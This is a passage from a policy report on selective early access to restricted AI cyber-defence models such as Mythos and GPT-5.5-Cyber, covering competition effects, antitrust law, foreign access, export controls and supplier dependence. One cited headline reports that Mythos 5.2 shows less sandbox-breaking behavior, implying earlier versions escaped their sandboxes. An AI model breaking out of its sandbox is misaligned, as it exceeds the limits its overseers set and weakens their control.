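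## Whether early access strengthens large incumbents

Early access has given some large companies an advantage of several months over their competitors, but there is little public evidence yet that the advantage will last. Increased sales aren't an example of entrenchment if they come from a better product or from customers becoming more afraid of hackers.

In June Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. Security companies had long competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also competed on access to models the two developers controlled. Axios added that selective access lets the developers make money from models they consider too dangerous for general sale.

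Early access could favour large companies in five ways. They might repair their own products earlier, sell security tools that rivals can't match, or more easily cover the cost of qualifying for access. Some also fund or distribute the models, and some may help write the standards that everyone else must follow.

### How long outsiders waited

The length of the advantage depended on what an outsider wanted to use the model for. A company that needed a strong model for programming or accounting waited 63 days, from the launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of Fable 5. The government's June directive then interrupted that access for more than two weeks.

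Security teams waited much longer because Fable 5 blocked high-risk cyber requests, and Anthropic didn't let ordinary applicants seek direct access to Mythos until 6 October.

| Event | Date (2026) | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 goes on general sale, with cyber safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders | 22 June | 76 |
| Claude Enterprise customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 | 21 August | 136 |
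| Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Late August | About 143 |
| Anthropic accepts applications for direct use of Mythos | 6 October | 182 |

Ordinary applicants waited 182 days, nearly three times the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Many launch partners had also used the model for several weeks before 7 April.

Outsiders had roughly comparable alternatives before October. A well-informed competitor might have found a substitute in GPT-5.5-Cyber after 11 weeks or, if OpenAI refused it access, in GLM-5.3 after about five months. But Glasswing members had Mythos 5 by then, so a substitute for Mythos Preview didn't necessarily match what they had.

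The GPT-5.6 preview gave about 20 customers a lead of only 13 days. That is enough time to try out a model, but probably not to build a product that competitors can't copy.

### Earlier repair of a company's own products

In April, Madhavi Singh gave the example of Google in the competition-policy publication ProMarket, writing that the company could use Mythos Preview to repair its browser before its competitors repaired theirs. Once a similar model became public, the competitors' products might be more vulnerable, which would give customers a reason to prefer Google's.

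*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, supports the first part of this argument. It found that access led companies to disclose more vulnerabilities, with no detectable fall in quality or slowdown in repairs. However, Anthropic didn't choose the members at random, so other differences between members and outsiders could explain some of the increase.

Browsers are a poor example of early access strengthening a large incumbent. Mozilla, which competes with Google, also had Mythos Preview and used it to repair Firefox. Several other browsers use the same open-source code as Chrome and can adopt Google's repairs. The argument is stronger for products that share little code, such as two competing hospital-records systems, if only one maker has access.

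Even then, customers may not notice the difference. They can't see the flaws that a company hasn't found, and a company that announces 100 repairs may look less secure than one that announces five. A serious attack on the slower company would be much easier to notice.

The advantage should also shrink once the competitor gets access. Suppose each company's product starts with 100 serious flaws, and that a company repairs 60% of its remaining flaws in six months with the model and 20% without it. After six months, the company with early access has 40 flaws left and its competitor has 80. If both then use the model for another six months, they have 16 and 32 left, and the gap has fallen from 40 flaws to 16.

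Researchers could test this by comparing products whose makers got access in April with similar products whose makers got it in October. If the October group suffered more break-ins between those months, lost customers as a result, and still hadn't won them back a year or two later, the early repairs would have helped to entrench the April group.

### Security vendors and their rivals

A better model can directly improve a security company's product. Singh points out that Glasswing included CrowdStrike but left out smaller security firms. The research firm Forrester argued in *The 10 Consequences Nobody's Writing About Yet* that many security vendors had come to depend heavily on Anthropic, at least until another developer released a comparable model.

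Some large vendors had early help from both Anthropic and OpenAI. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists eight of the launch partners that OpenAI announced in May. Four of them, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, were also in Anthropic's Glasswing. The other four, Oracle, Akamai, Fortinet and Zscaler, are also established companies. Small vendors outside both programmes had no early help from either developer.

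Sales figures alone can't show how much early access mattered. Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* quotes Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, as saying that he had tried for eight years to interest other chief executives in cybersecurity and that Mythos had finally done it. Palo Alto Networks would probably have benefited from that interest even without access to the model. Its growth would be evidence of entrenchment only if it outpaced that of similar vendors without access.

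Small vendors may also be able to compete without a restricted model, as the results from Aisle and the open DeepSeek model suggest. Forrester thinks finding bugs no longer sets a testing firm apart, and that customers will pay for help interpreting results, deciding what to fix first and making repairs. A small firm with excellent staff could do this work well, although large vendors already know many customers' systems.

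Axios suggested watching whether approved users build products that others can't match. A large buyer could check this by planting the same flaws in several copies of a system and asking vendors with and without access to find and fix them for the same price. If the approved vendors clearly did better, that would show that access matters. Early access would have entrenched them only if they also kept their customers after competitors got the same models, for example because they had used their lead to sign long contracts.

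### Who can sell services built on restricted models

OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network is made up of partners that sell products and services built on its cyber models. OpenAI counts more than 35 of these offerings, but there may be fewer partners, because one partner may have several offerings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* names Cisco and Okta among the companies involved.

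A vendor that wants to join fills in an interest form. OpenAI contacts the vendor if the proposed use is a good fit, and OpenAI's engineers then help it build and test the product.

OpenAI presents membership as a way to stand out from competitors, telling prospective partners that they can "create differentiated offerings". It doesn't guarantee applicants a place, access to a model or a launch date, which could be a serious problem for a startup that has to tell investors when its main product will be ready.

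The programme is open to specialist firms as well as large security companies and consultancies. But the partners that OpenAI and the press have named are mostly large, and OpenAI's public pages don't show how many small vendors applied or got in.

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 to security vendors, starting with its existing partners, many of which had already built products on Claude Opus. It invited other vendors to register their interest. Customers of Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, could use Mythos 5 the same day, while the partners' products were still "coming soon". Claude Security may compete with some of those products, and if so, Anthropic gave itself a head start over its partners.

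Smaller vendors take part in Anthropic's verification programme. Cycode and Escape have announced that they joined, and Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported in August that ArmorCode had too. Lagonsin wrote that ArmorCode would get Anthropic's most advanced models, but the programme then covered only Opus and Sonnet. Members also need separate approval to sell services built on the models. These announcements show that small vendors can get access for their own research, but not that they can compete on equal terms.

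The developers may benefit most. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* describes how Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners for a new tool, then expanded it shortly before launch until it competed with their products. It also quotes the investor Martin Casado, who predicted that eventually only the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them. Casado sits on the board of Cursor, which competes with one of Anthropic's products, so he has an interest in the dispute. If he is right, the developers that now favour CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could later put them at a disadvantage.

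### The fixed cost of qualifying

Suppose a company has to spend $200,000 on security controls, staff certifications and legal advice to qualify for a restricted model and sell services with it. This is 0.0002% of revenue for a company with $100 billion in annual sales, but 4% for one with $5 million. If each company keeps half of any new revenue after other costs, each needs $400,000 of new sales to recover the expense. The small company would have to increase its sales by 8%, and the large one by 0.0004%.

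The effort and expense of qualifying depend heavily on the tier. A company that already uses secure logins may need only a few changes and some time to apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and even an individual on a Pro plan can apply. The stricter controls for Red Team Access could be expensive for a company that starts with none of them.

Delays and uncertainty add to the burden. A small testing firm could lose an important contract while it waits for a late Red Team review. Anthropic can also reduce or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Escape describes the development of offensive security tools as its "whole platform", so a mistaken withdrawal could disrupt most of its business, while a company like Cisco would lose one tool among many.

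The best reply is that a security firm should have most of these controls anyway. If the small company would have spent $150,000 of the $200,000 to satisfy its customers, the programme adds only $50,000 to its costs, or 1% of the company's revenue. Anthropic's separate route for smaller testing firms also helps.

The developers could largely resolve this by publishing the number of applications, approvals and withdrawals for companies of different sizes, along with typical waiting times. If small firms were rejected or withdrew much more often than large ones that do similar work, the costs would probably be holding them back. Researchers would also have to survey firms that never applied, since the developers' figures would leave out those most discouraged by the costs.

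### Companies that also fund or distribute the models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part in Glasswing and sell access to Mythos through their cloud platforms. Some also own stakes in AI developers, so they can profit as users, sellers and investors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from July, reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue until 2030.

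Large incumbents' role as sellers may matter most in the long run. National Law Review's *Critical AI Competition Question* argues that control over distribution can matter more than having the best product. Microsoft, for example, can add AI to the email and office software that businesses already use, which makes it harder for a competitor to reach the same customers. A restricted model could have a similar effect if customers signed up with a large cloud provider to get it and then moved their other work there.

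The public evidence doesn't show that investors get special treatment. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock can't yet join Anthropic's verification programme, while customers of Google and Microsoft can, so Amazon's investment in Anthropic hasn't secured it the best terms. OpenAI also sells its cyber models through Amazon, despite Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may still gain an advantage over smaller cloud providers, which Anthropic doesn't list among its sales channels for Mythos.

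The contracts between the developers and the cloud companies would be better evidence, because they would show whether an investor helps decide who gets access, receives early notice of new models or has exclusive sales rights. Usage records could show whether customers who came for a restricted model moved other work to the same cloud.

### Participants' influence on standards

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it planned to work with leading security organisations on recommendations for the AI era, possibly including how companies disclose flaws and update software, and standards for regulated industries. It also invited other AI companies to help it set standards for the industry. Singh worries that practices developed by Glasswing members could become de facto standards and keep competitors out.

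Members might find that they can repair every critical flaw within seven days with Mythos, and recommend this as the normal deadline. If a hospital regulator adopted that deadline, the rule would favor vendors with access to the model as well as those with good security. A small software vendor without access might miss the deadline and lose its hospital customers, even if its product had few flaws.

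Standards can also help small companies, which otherwise have to work out good practice for themselves. Abbott (2026) argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that common standards and safety tests usually reduce costs and make it easier for new companies to compete. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks the important question is whether a process serves real technical aims or excludes competitors without a good reason.

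This is the most speculative of the five concerns, because Anthropic described recommendations, not binding rules. It would become serious if a regulator, insurer or large buyer required a tool that only approved users could get, or a repair speed that only they could meet. Those without access would have an especially strong complaint if they had no say in the rule.

### OpenAI Frontier and ordinary commercial access

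Large companies also get early access to AI for reasons unrelated to security. OpenAI Frontier, announced on 5 February, is a commercial platform for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in a company's own systems. TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises* lists the platform's first six customers as HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. OpenAI planned to embed engineers with customers to help connect the agents to existing software.

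The analyst Arun Chandrasekaran expected OpenAI to promise such customers faster access to its newest features. That access could also strengthen incumbents. State Farm, for example, might automate insurance work before a small insurer could afford similar help. State Farm could use the platform for almost any business purpose, whereas Glasswing members were supposed to use Mythos Preview only for defence.

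A company left out of OpenAI Frontier can buy a competing platform from Google, Microsoft, Amazon or IBM, among others. It also makes sense for OpenAI to start with a few customers, because the service depends on OpenAI's own engineers. Special access rules are therefore less necessary for Frontier than for a cyber model with few substitutes.

OpenAI's commercial and security partners overlap slightly. Oracle was among the first six Frontier customers, Cisco was also involved early, and both were Daybreak launch partners. The other six launch partners that IDM lists all sell security or network services. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen the launch partners mainly for their relevance to cyber defence, though existing business ties may have helped Oracle and Cisco.

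### Selective access under competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Singh argues that Glasswing could break this law in two ways. Its members privately exchange technical information, which might lead them to act alike in the market. The project could also count as a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies agree to deny something to their competitors. She thinks a court might treat such a refusal as automatically illegal.

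The complaint about information looks weak if members share only what they need to repair software. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) describes a case about much more sensitive data. The Justice Department accused Agri Stats of collecting detailed information about meat processors' prices, output and costs and passing it back to them in reports. Knowing about a memory error in a competitor's product wouldn't help a company raise prices in the same way, though knowing the competitor's release plans might help it compete less aggressively.

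The complaint about exclusion depends largely on who chose Glasswing's members. US law generally lets a company acting alone decide whom it sells to, and Anthropic appears to have made the decisions itself. But it consulted existing partners before the June expansion. Asking them which industries were most exposed would be largely unobjectionable, but letting CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks block a competitor would make Singh's argument much stronger.

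When a developer and the government jointly choose trusted partners under Executive Order 14409, their choice isn't in itself an agreement among competitors, because officials don't compete with the excluded companies. The legal risk would grow if several developers agreed on the same list or if existing partners helped write it.

Abbott is less suspicious of cooperation than Singh. He thinks unclear rules could stop companies from doing useful safety work, so he wants the government to presume that many AI collaborations are lawful. His comment doesn't discuss Glasswing, but the protection he proposes wouldn't cover "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification." In November, Singh's *Should the First Amendment Protect Prosocial Cartels?* (2026) argued for judging coordination with social aims under the rule of reason. So both would probably ask whether the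 security risk justified excluding qualified competitors.

A court could also ask whether a less restrictive arrangement would have worked. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts a small, closed group of users with OpenAI's broader Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic could reply that Mythos Preview was more dangerous than OpenAI's models at the time, and that it needed months to build a verification system. This defence would have been good in April but was weaker by September, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

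Companies have had little official guidance on these questions. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February, and according to *The “Safety” Cartel* they had not issued any by July.

European law might not make access easier. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a dominant company has to open its infrastructure to others only in very limited circumstances. Recent cases have examined access restrictions and companies that favour their own products. A security vendor might use those cases to challenge the early use of Mythos 5 in Claude Security, but it would first have to show that Anthropic is dominant. That would be difficult while OpenAI, Google and others offer competing models.

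Two other antitrust disputes are about the speed of AI development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a lawsuit by users who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of agreeing to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* covers AI companies' request for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Neither dispute would settle whether a developer can give a restricted model to some security companies but not others.

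### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish their criteria for access. Anthropic already lists its requirements, which lets applicants prepare, and OpenAI could explain what makes a product a good fit for its partner programme. But published criteria don't help a company that can't afford to meet them, and developers still have discretion in applying them. Unfair decisions would be easier to correct if developers gave reasons for each rejection and let applicants appeal to someone outside the sales team.

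A time limit on exclusivity would help competing security vendors more. A developer could promise to accept applications from all qualified defenders 90 days after the first partners get a model. Under that rule, outsiders could have applied for Mythos on 6 July, 92 days earlier than they did. The model wouldn't go on general sale, because applicants would still have to pass the developer's checks.

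The main danger is that a developer would rush those checks or delay access for its first partners until it could give everyone access. A short extension with published reasons would reduce the pressure to rush and make repeated delays easy to see.

Developers could also require participants to share more of what they learn. A vendor might have to promptly report flaws in shared code to its maintainers, and publish useful methods for finding flaws 60 days after the repair. The delay would give the vendor a short lead as a reward for developing the method. Abbott suggests using independent administrators and access controls when competitors exchange information, which could help keep prices and product plans out of these reports.

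Reserving places for small vendors would help directly, but it could increase the risk of a leak. In the earlier example, each of 50 participants had a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, which made the total risk about 5%. Adding ten participants with equally good security would raise it to about 6%. If each of the ten had a 0.5% chance instead, the total would be nearly 10%.

Developers could reduce that risk by paying for small vendors' security controls. Preparing ten vendors at $200,000 each would cost $2 million, or 2% of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing. This would probably do more for competition than giving $2 million in credits to the largest members, which can easily pay for their own use.

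Singh recommends that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department views a planned collaboration. The department could examine how long the exclusivity should last and how members may use the model. It handled such requests quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favourable letter makes later enforcement much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

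The independent body that Anthropic has suggested for projects like Glasswing could separate decisions about access from the developers' sales. It could also entrench large companies further if the largest participants paid for it and controlled the votes. At a minimum, companies shouldn't vote on their competitors' applications, and small vendors and infrastructure operators should have a real say in the rules.

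The body would still need the developers' cooperation because they control the models. They could agree to follow its decisions on who qualifies while keeping the power to suspend an account in an emergency. This arrangement would be most useful for choosing among security vendors, since Anthropic and OpenAI now sell security products and have a conflict of interest when they decide which competitors can use their best models.

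## Access for other countries and reliance on a few suppliers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, so a foreign operator needs a US company's approval to use their strongest cyber models, and the US government can overrule that approval. In June, foreign members of Project Glasswing had Mythos 5 for at most three days before the export-control directive ended their access. US organisations lost the model too, but more than 100 of them got it back two weeks later. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved even after the White House eased the restrictions.

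### Who has access outside the United States

Until the June expansion, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only non-US organisation known to have access to Mythos Preview, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. The newspaper named 14 countries whose organisations were about to get access: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list came from one unnamed person, and Anthropic declined to confirm it to IDM.

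Nearly all of these countries are rich and have close ties to the United States. None is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, though the list may be incomplete. A country can also be on the list because of a single organisation. Belgium may be included because Swift and Euroclear are based there, and their access would not help a Belgian water company.

NATO may well have had access since June, but the evidence that it joined Project Glasswing is weak and still comes only from press reports. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), for example, only repeats the Financial Times, which relied on anonymous sources. The Financial Times also reported prematurely that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been given access. Anthropic had offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides then spent months negotiating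 its type and scope. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was 156 days after the launch of Mythos Preview, and by then anyone could download GLM-5.3.

ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released that month, and neither did AISI, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. So even a close ally's access can change from one version to the next.

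Neither agency runs a power grid or a hospital, and their access doesn't extend to the operators in their countries. Those operators have some indirect routes. Claude Enterprise customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. In August, ThaiCERT told Thai defenders about access through security partners' products (*Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Glasswing members may also share their findings with outside security teams and regulators.

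Verified security teams at US public bodies can also use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for sensitive US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The contractor Booz Allen said that one analyst with Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days, and that a review of that size had previously taken a larger team several months. A foreign ministry can't get access through GovCloud, but it can apply for Anthropic's ordinary tiers, whose published rules don't require a government red team to be American.

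### What governments and regulators have said

The launch of Mythos Preview alarmed banks, regulators and governments outside the United States, and they lobbied Anthropic for access or briefings on what the model had found. The Financial Times didn't name them or say whether central banks were among them. A briefing might be enough for a bank regulator, which could tell the banks it supervises to install a particular patch, but it would be much less useful to a bank that needs to search its own code.

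The European Commission has spoken more openly. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) covered its action plan on 7 July, a week after the US controls ended. On 30 November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned that depending on AI from abroad would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* shows that she was arguing for European AI in general, in industries from farming to space, and not complaining about Mythos in particular. But the June directive is a good example of the risk she described.

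Many European organisations would still be exposed even if they had access to the restricted models. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others in the EU took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, and 43% had run no security assessment in a year (Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026)). April's head start lasted just under five months for exploit-writing, so a company that takes more than three months to install patches would use up most of it on installation alone.

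### How access rules would divide one bank

The United States used two different definitions of a foreign user for AI models in June. Access to OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 depended on where the organisation was based. Its partners were US-based, but their employees overseas could also use the models, according to The New Indian Express. The directive against Anthropic defined foreign users by nationality, and Anthropic said it couldn't reliably comply.

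A November rule on advanced chips exempts some companies based on ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if they meet reporting requirements. The rule doesn't cover access to models, but officials could write a similar rule for them.

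Suppose a bank has 40 security staff in New York, 30 of them US citizens, and 60 in Frankfurt, 5 of them US citizens. If the bank is German, the New York staff work for a US subsidiary. If it is American, all 100 work for the same US company. The table shows how many of the 100 could use a restricted model under each rule.

| Rule | German bank | American bank |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation is based in the US; its overseas staff are included | 40 (New York) | 100 |
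| The ultimate parent is based in the US | 0 | 100 |
| The user is a US citizen | 35 (30 in New York, 5 in Frankfurt) | 35 |

The ownership rule is the harshest for the German bank, because its New York team would get no access even though it protects American customers' money. The nationality rule does the most damage to an American bank, because only some people on each team could use the model. In Frankfurt, only five could. If the Frankfurt team handles attacks when it is night in New York, on some nights none of those five might be on duty.

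Rules like this also give people a reason to get around them. An American analyst at a bank in Frankfurt might type in her German colleagues' questions, and the bank's records would no longer show who was really using the model. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned of such workarounds in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and said a blunt restriction could slow patching.

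Foreign ownership does create a real danger, because a foreign government could force a parent company to hand over its subsidiary's access. But that danger is much greater in some countries than in others. The chip rule accounts for this with separate restrictions on companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A rule for models that named particular countries would not restrict the German bank.

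Anthropic's published requirements now include no test of nationality or ownership, although the company considers where an organisation operates. The bank's two teams could still get different access if they have separate Claude accounts, because each would have to apply. New York might get Red Team Access while Frankfurt gets only Defense Access. A team that wants to test the infrastructure for transfers between banks may need Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. US officials could therefore influence whether a German bank may use Mythos to test a European payment system, even if the system's owner and the German authorities have agreed to the test.

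### Losing a model after relying on it

An operator that gets access is no longer excluded, but it may come to depend on the model. It might cut back on outside testing, or hire fewer analysts because the model checks security alerts. The supplier could then withdraw the model, a government could order it switched off, or the service could fail. An outage of a few hours would hardly matter to a code scan that runs for a week, but it could matter a great deal during an attack.

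Suppose a bank receives 300 alerts a day, of which the model handles 250 and the staff 50. If the bank lost the model for 19 days, the time between the June directive and when Anthropic began restoring access, 4,750 alerts would pile up. If it could switch to an older model that handles 200 a day, the backlog would be 950.

The main reported effect of the actual interruption was lost time. More than 100 executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Gloster said the halt cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) links to a June report that parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5 amid the supply chain dispute with Anthropic. None of these accounts identifies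 an attack that succeeded or a flaw that stayed open because of the shutdown.

But the same order would probably do more harm today than it did in June. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been out for only three days then, so hardly anyone could have built a defence around them, and Glasswing members should still have had Mythos Preview. Security teams have now had months to work Mythos into their routines.

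### Shared blind spots

If many operators use the same model, they may all miss the same flaws. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them and missed about 190. If a thousand operators ran the same test with the same model, they would miss mostly the same ones, so together they would find few more than a single operator would.

A second model helps if it fails on different flaws. Suppose each of two models misses a tenth of all flaws. If their failures are unrelated, the share that both miss is

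0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same flaws, it stays at 10%. The true figure is probably well above 1%, since developers train their models on much of the same public code. For widely used software the gain can reach everyone, because it takes only one defender with a different model to find the flaw and get it patched.

There is some evidence that models differ in which bugs they find. According to Anthropic, a security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic did not name the firm and was promoting its own product. The result shows what a team might miss without Mythos, but an operator also needs to know what a team might miss by using only Mythos.

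### Several suppliers

ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got Anthropic's Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). An agency with two suppliers can keep working if one has an outage or closes the agency's account, and it can compare what their models find.

Keeping a backup model requires a second application, a second set of security controls and staff who know both systems. A large bank can manage that more easily than a town's water department. The backup is only useful if the team has practised with it, so an operator would be wise to switch off its main model for a day every few months and see what stops working.

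Using two American suppliers gives a foreign organisation little protection against restrictions by the US government. In the last days of June, such an organisation could use neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding Google as a third supplier would not have removed that risk, because the same government could restrict all three.

### Open-weight and domestic models

Open-weight models are the best protection against another cutoff like June's, because no government or supplier can switch off a model that an operator has downloaded and runs on its own machines. GLM-5.3 is weaker than the leading closed models in long attacks, but a backup only has to be good enough to keep the most urgent work going for a few weeks.

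The operator has to buy or rent suitable hardware and employ someone to run it. It also has to decide whether it trusts a Chinese model with the code that controls, say, a power grid. Keeping the machine off the internet would stop the model from sending anything out, but staff would still have to check every patch it wrote. Z.ai could also decide not to publish its next model, and the backup would then slowly fall behind.

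A domestic model would give a country more control but cost far more. Von der Leyen concedes that Europe may be behind in building frontier models. The EU has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and startups time on European supercomputers, and plans seven larger sites where companies could train advanced models. A blueprint presented alongside her speech sets goals for 2030, including 15% of the world's computing capacity for Europe. These resources and plans don't yet show that a European model can do what Mythos does. Countries covered by the new chip rule face another obstacle. A Brazilian company may need a US licence for the chips to train its own model, while an American company building a data centre in Brazil can be exempt. Brazil could therefore host more computing capacity without becoming less dependent on American companies.

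### Contracts and agreements between governments

A contract can protect an operator against its supplier's own decisions. It could require three months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model, guarantee access to an older one in the meantime, and let the operator keep its records of past findings. The supplier would probably charge for this and would still want to cut off a stolen account immediately. Anthropic's published terms are much less generous and leave withdrawal over policy violations to the company's sole discretion.

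No contract would have kept Mythos 5 running after 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the government's directive. A promise of access to an older model would still have been of some use, since the directive did not apply to Anthropic's other models.

Only governments can deal with the risk of a government order, and the record so far isn't encouraging. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, but the directive covered their citizens along with everyone else's. The EU took more than three months to get access to one model for one agency.

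The partial reversal on 26 June, which exempted a list of US organisations and their foreign employees, suggests what a better agreement might look like. Allied governments could negotiate a similar list of their own grid operators, hospitals and payment systems in advance, so that a future order would exempt them from the start. Each government would have to vet its operators to a standard that Washington accepts, and would probably have to share information about their weaknesses. Washington could still remove an ally's operator from the list, but it would have to do so deliberately rather than as a side effect of an order aimed at someone else.
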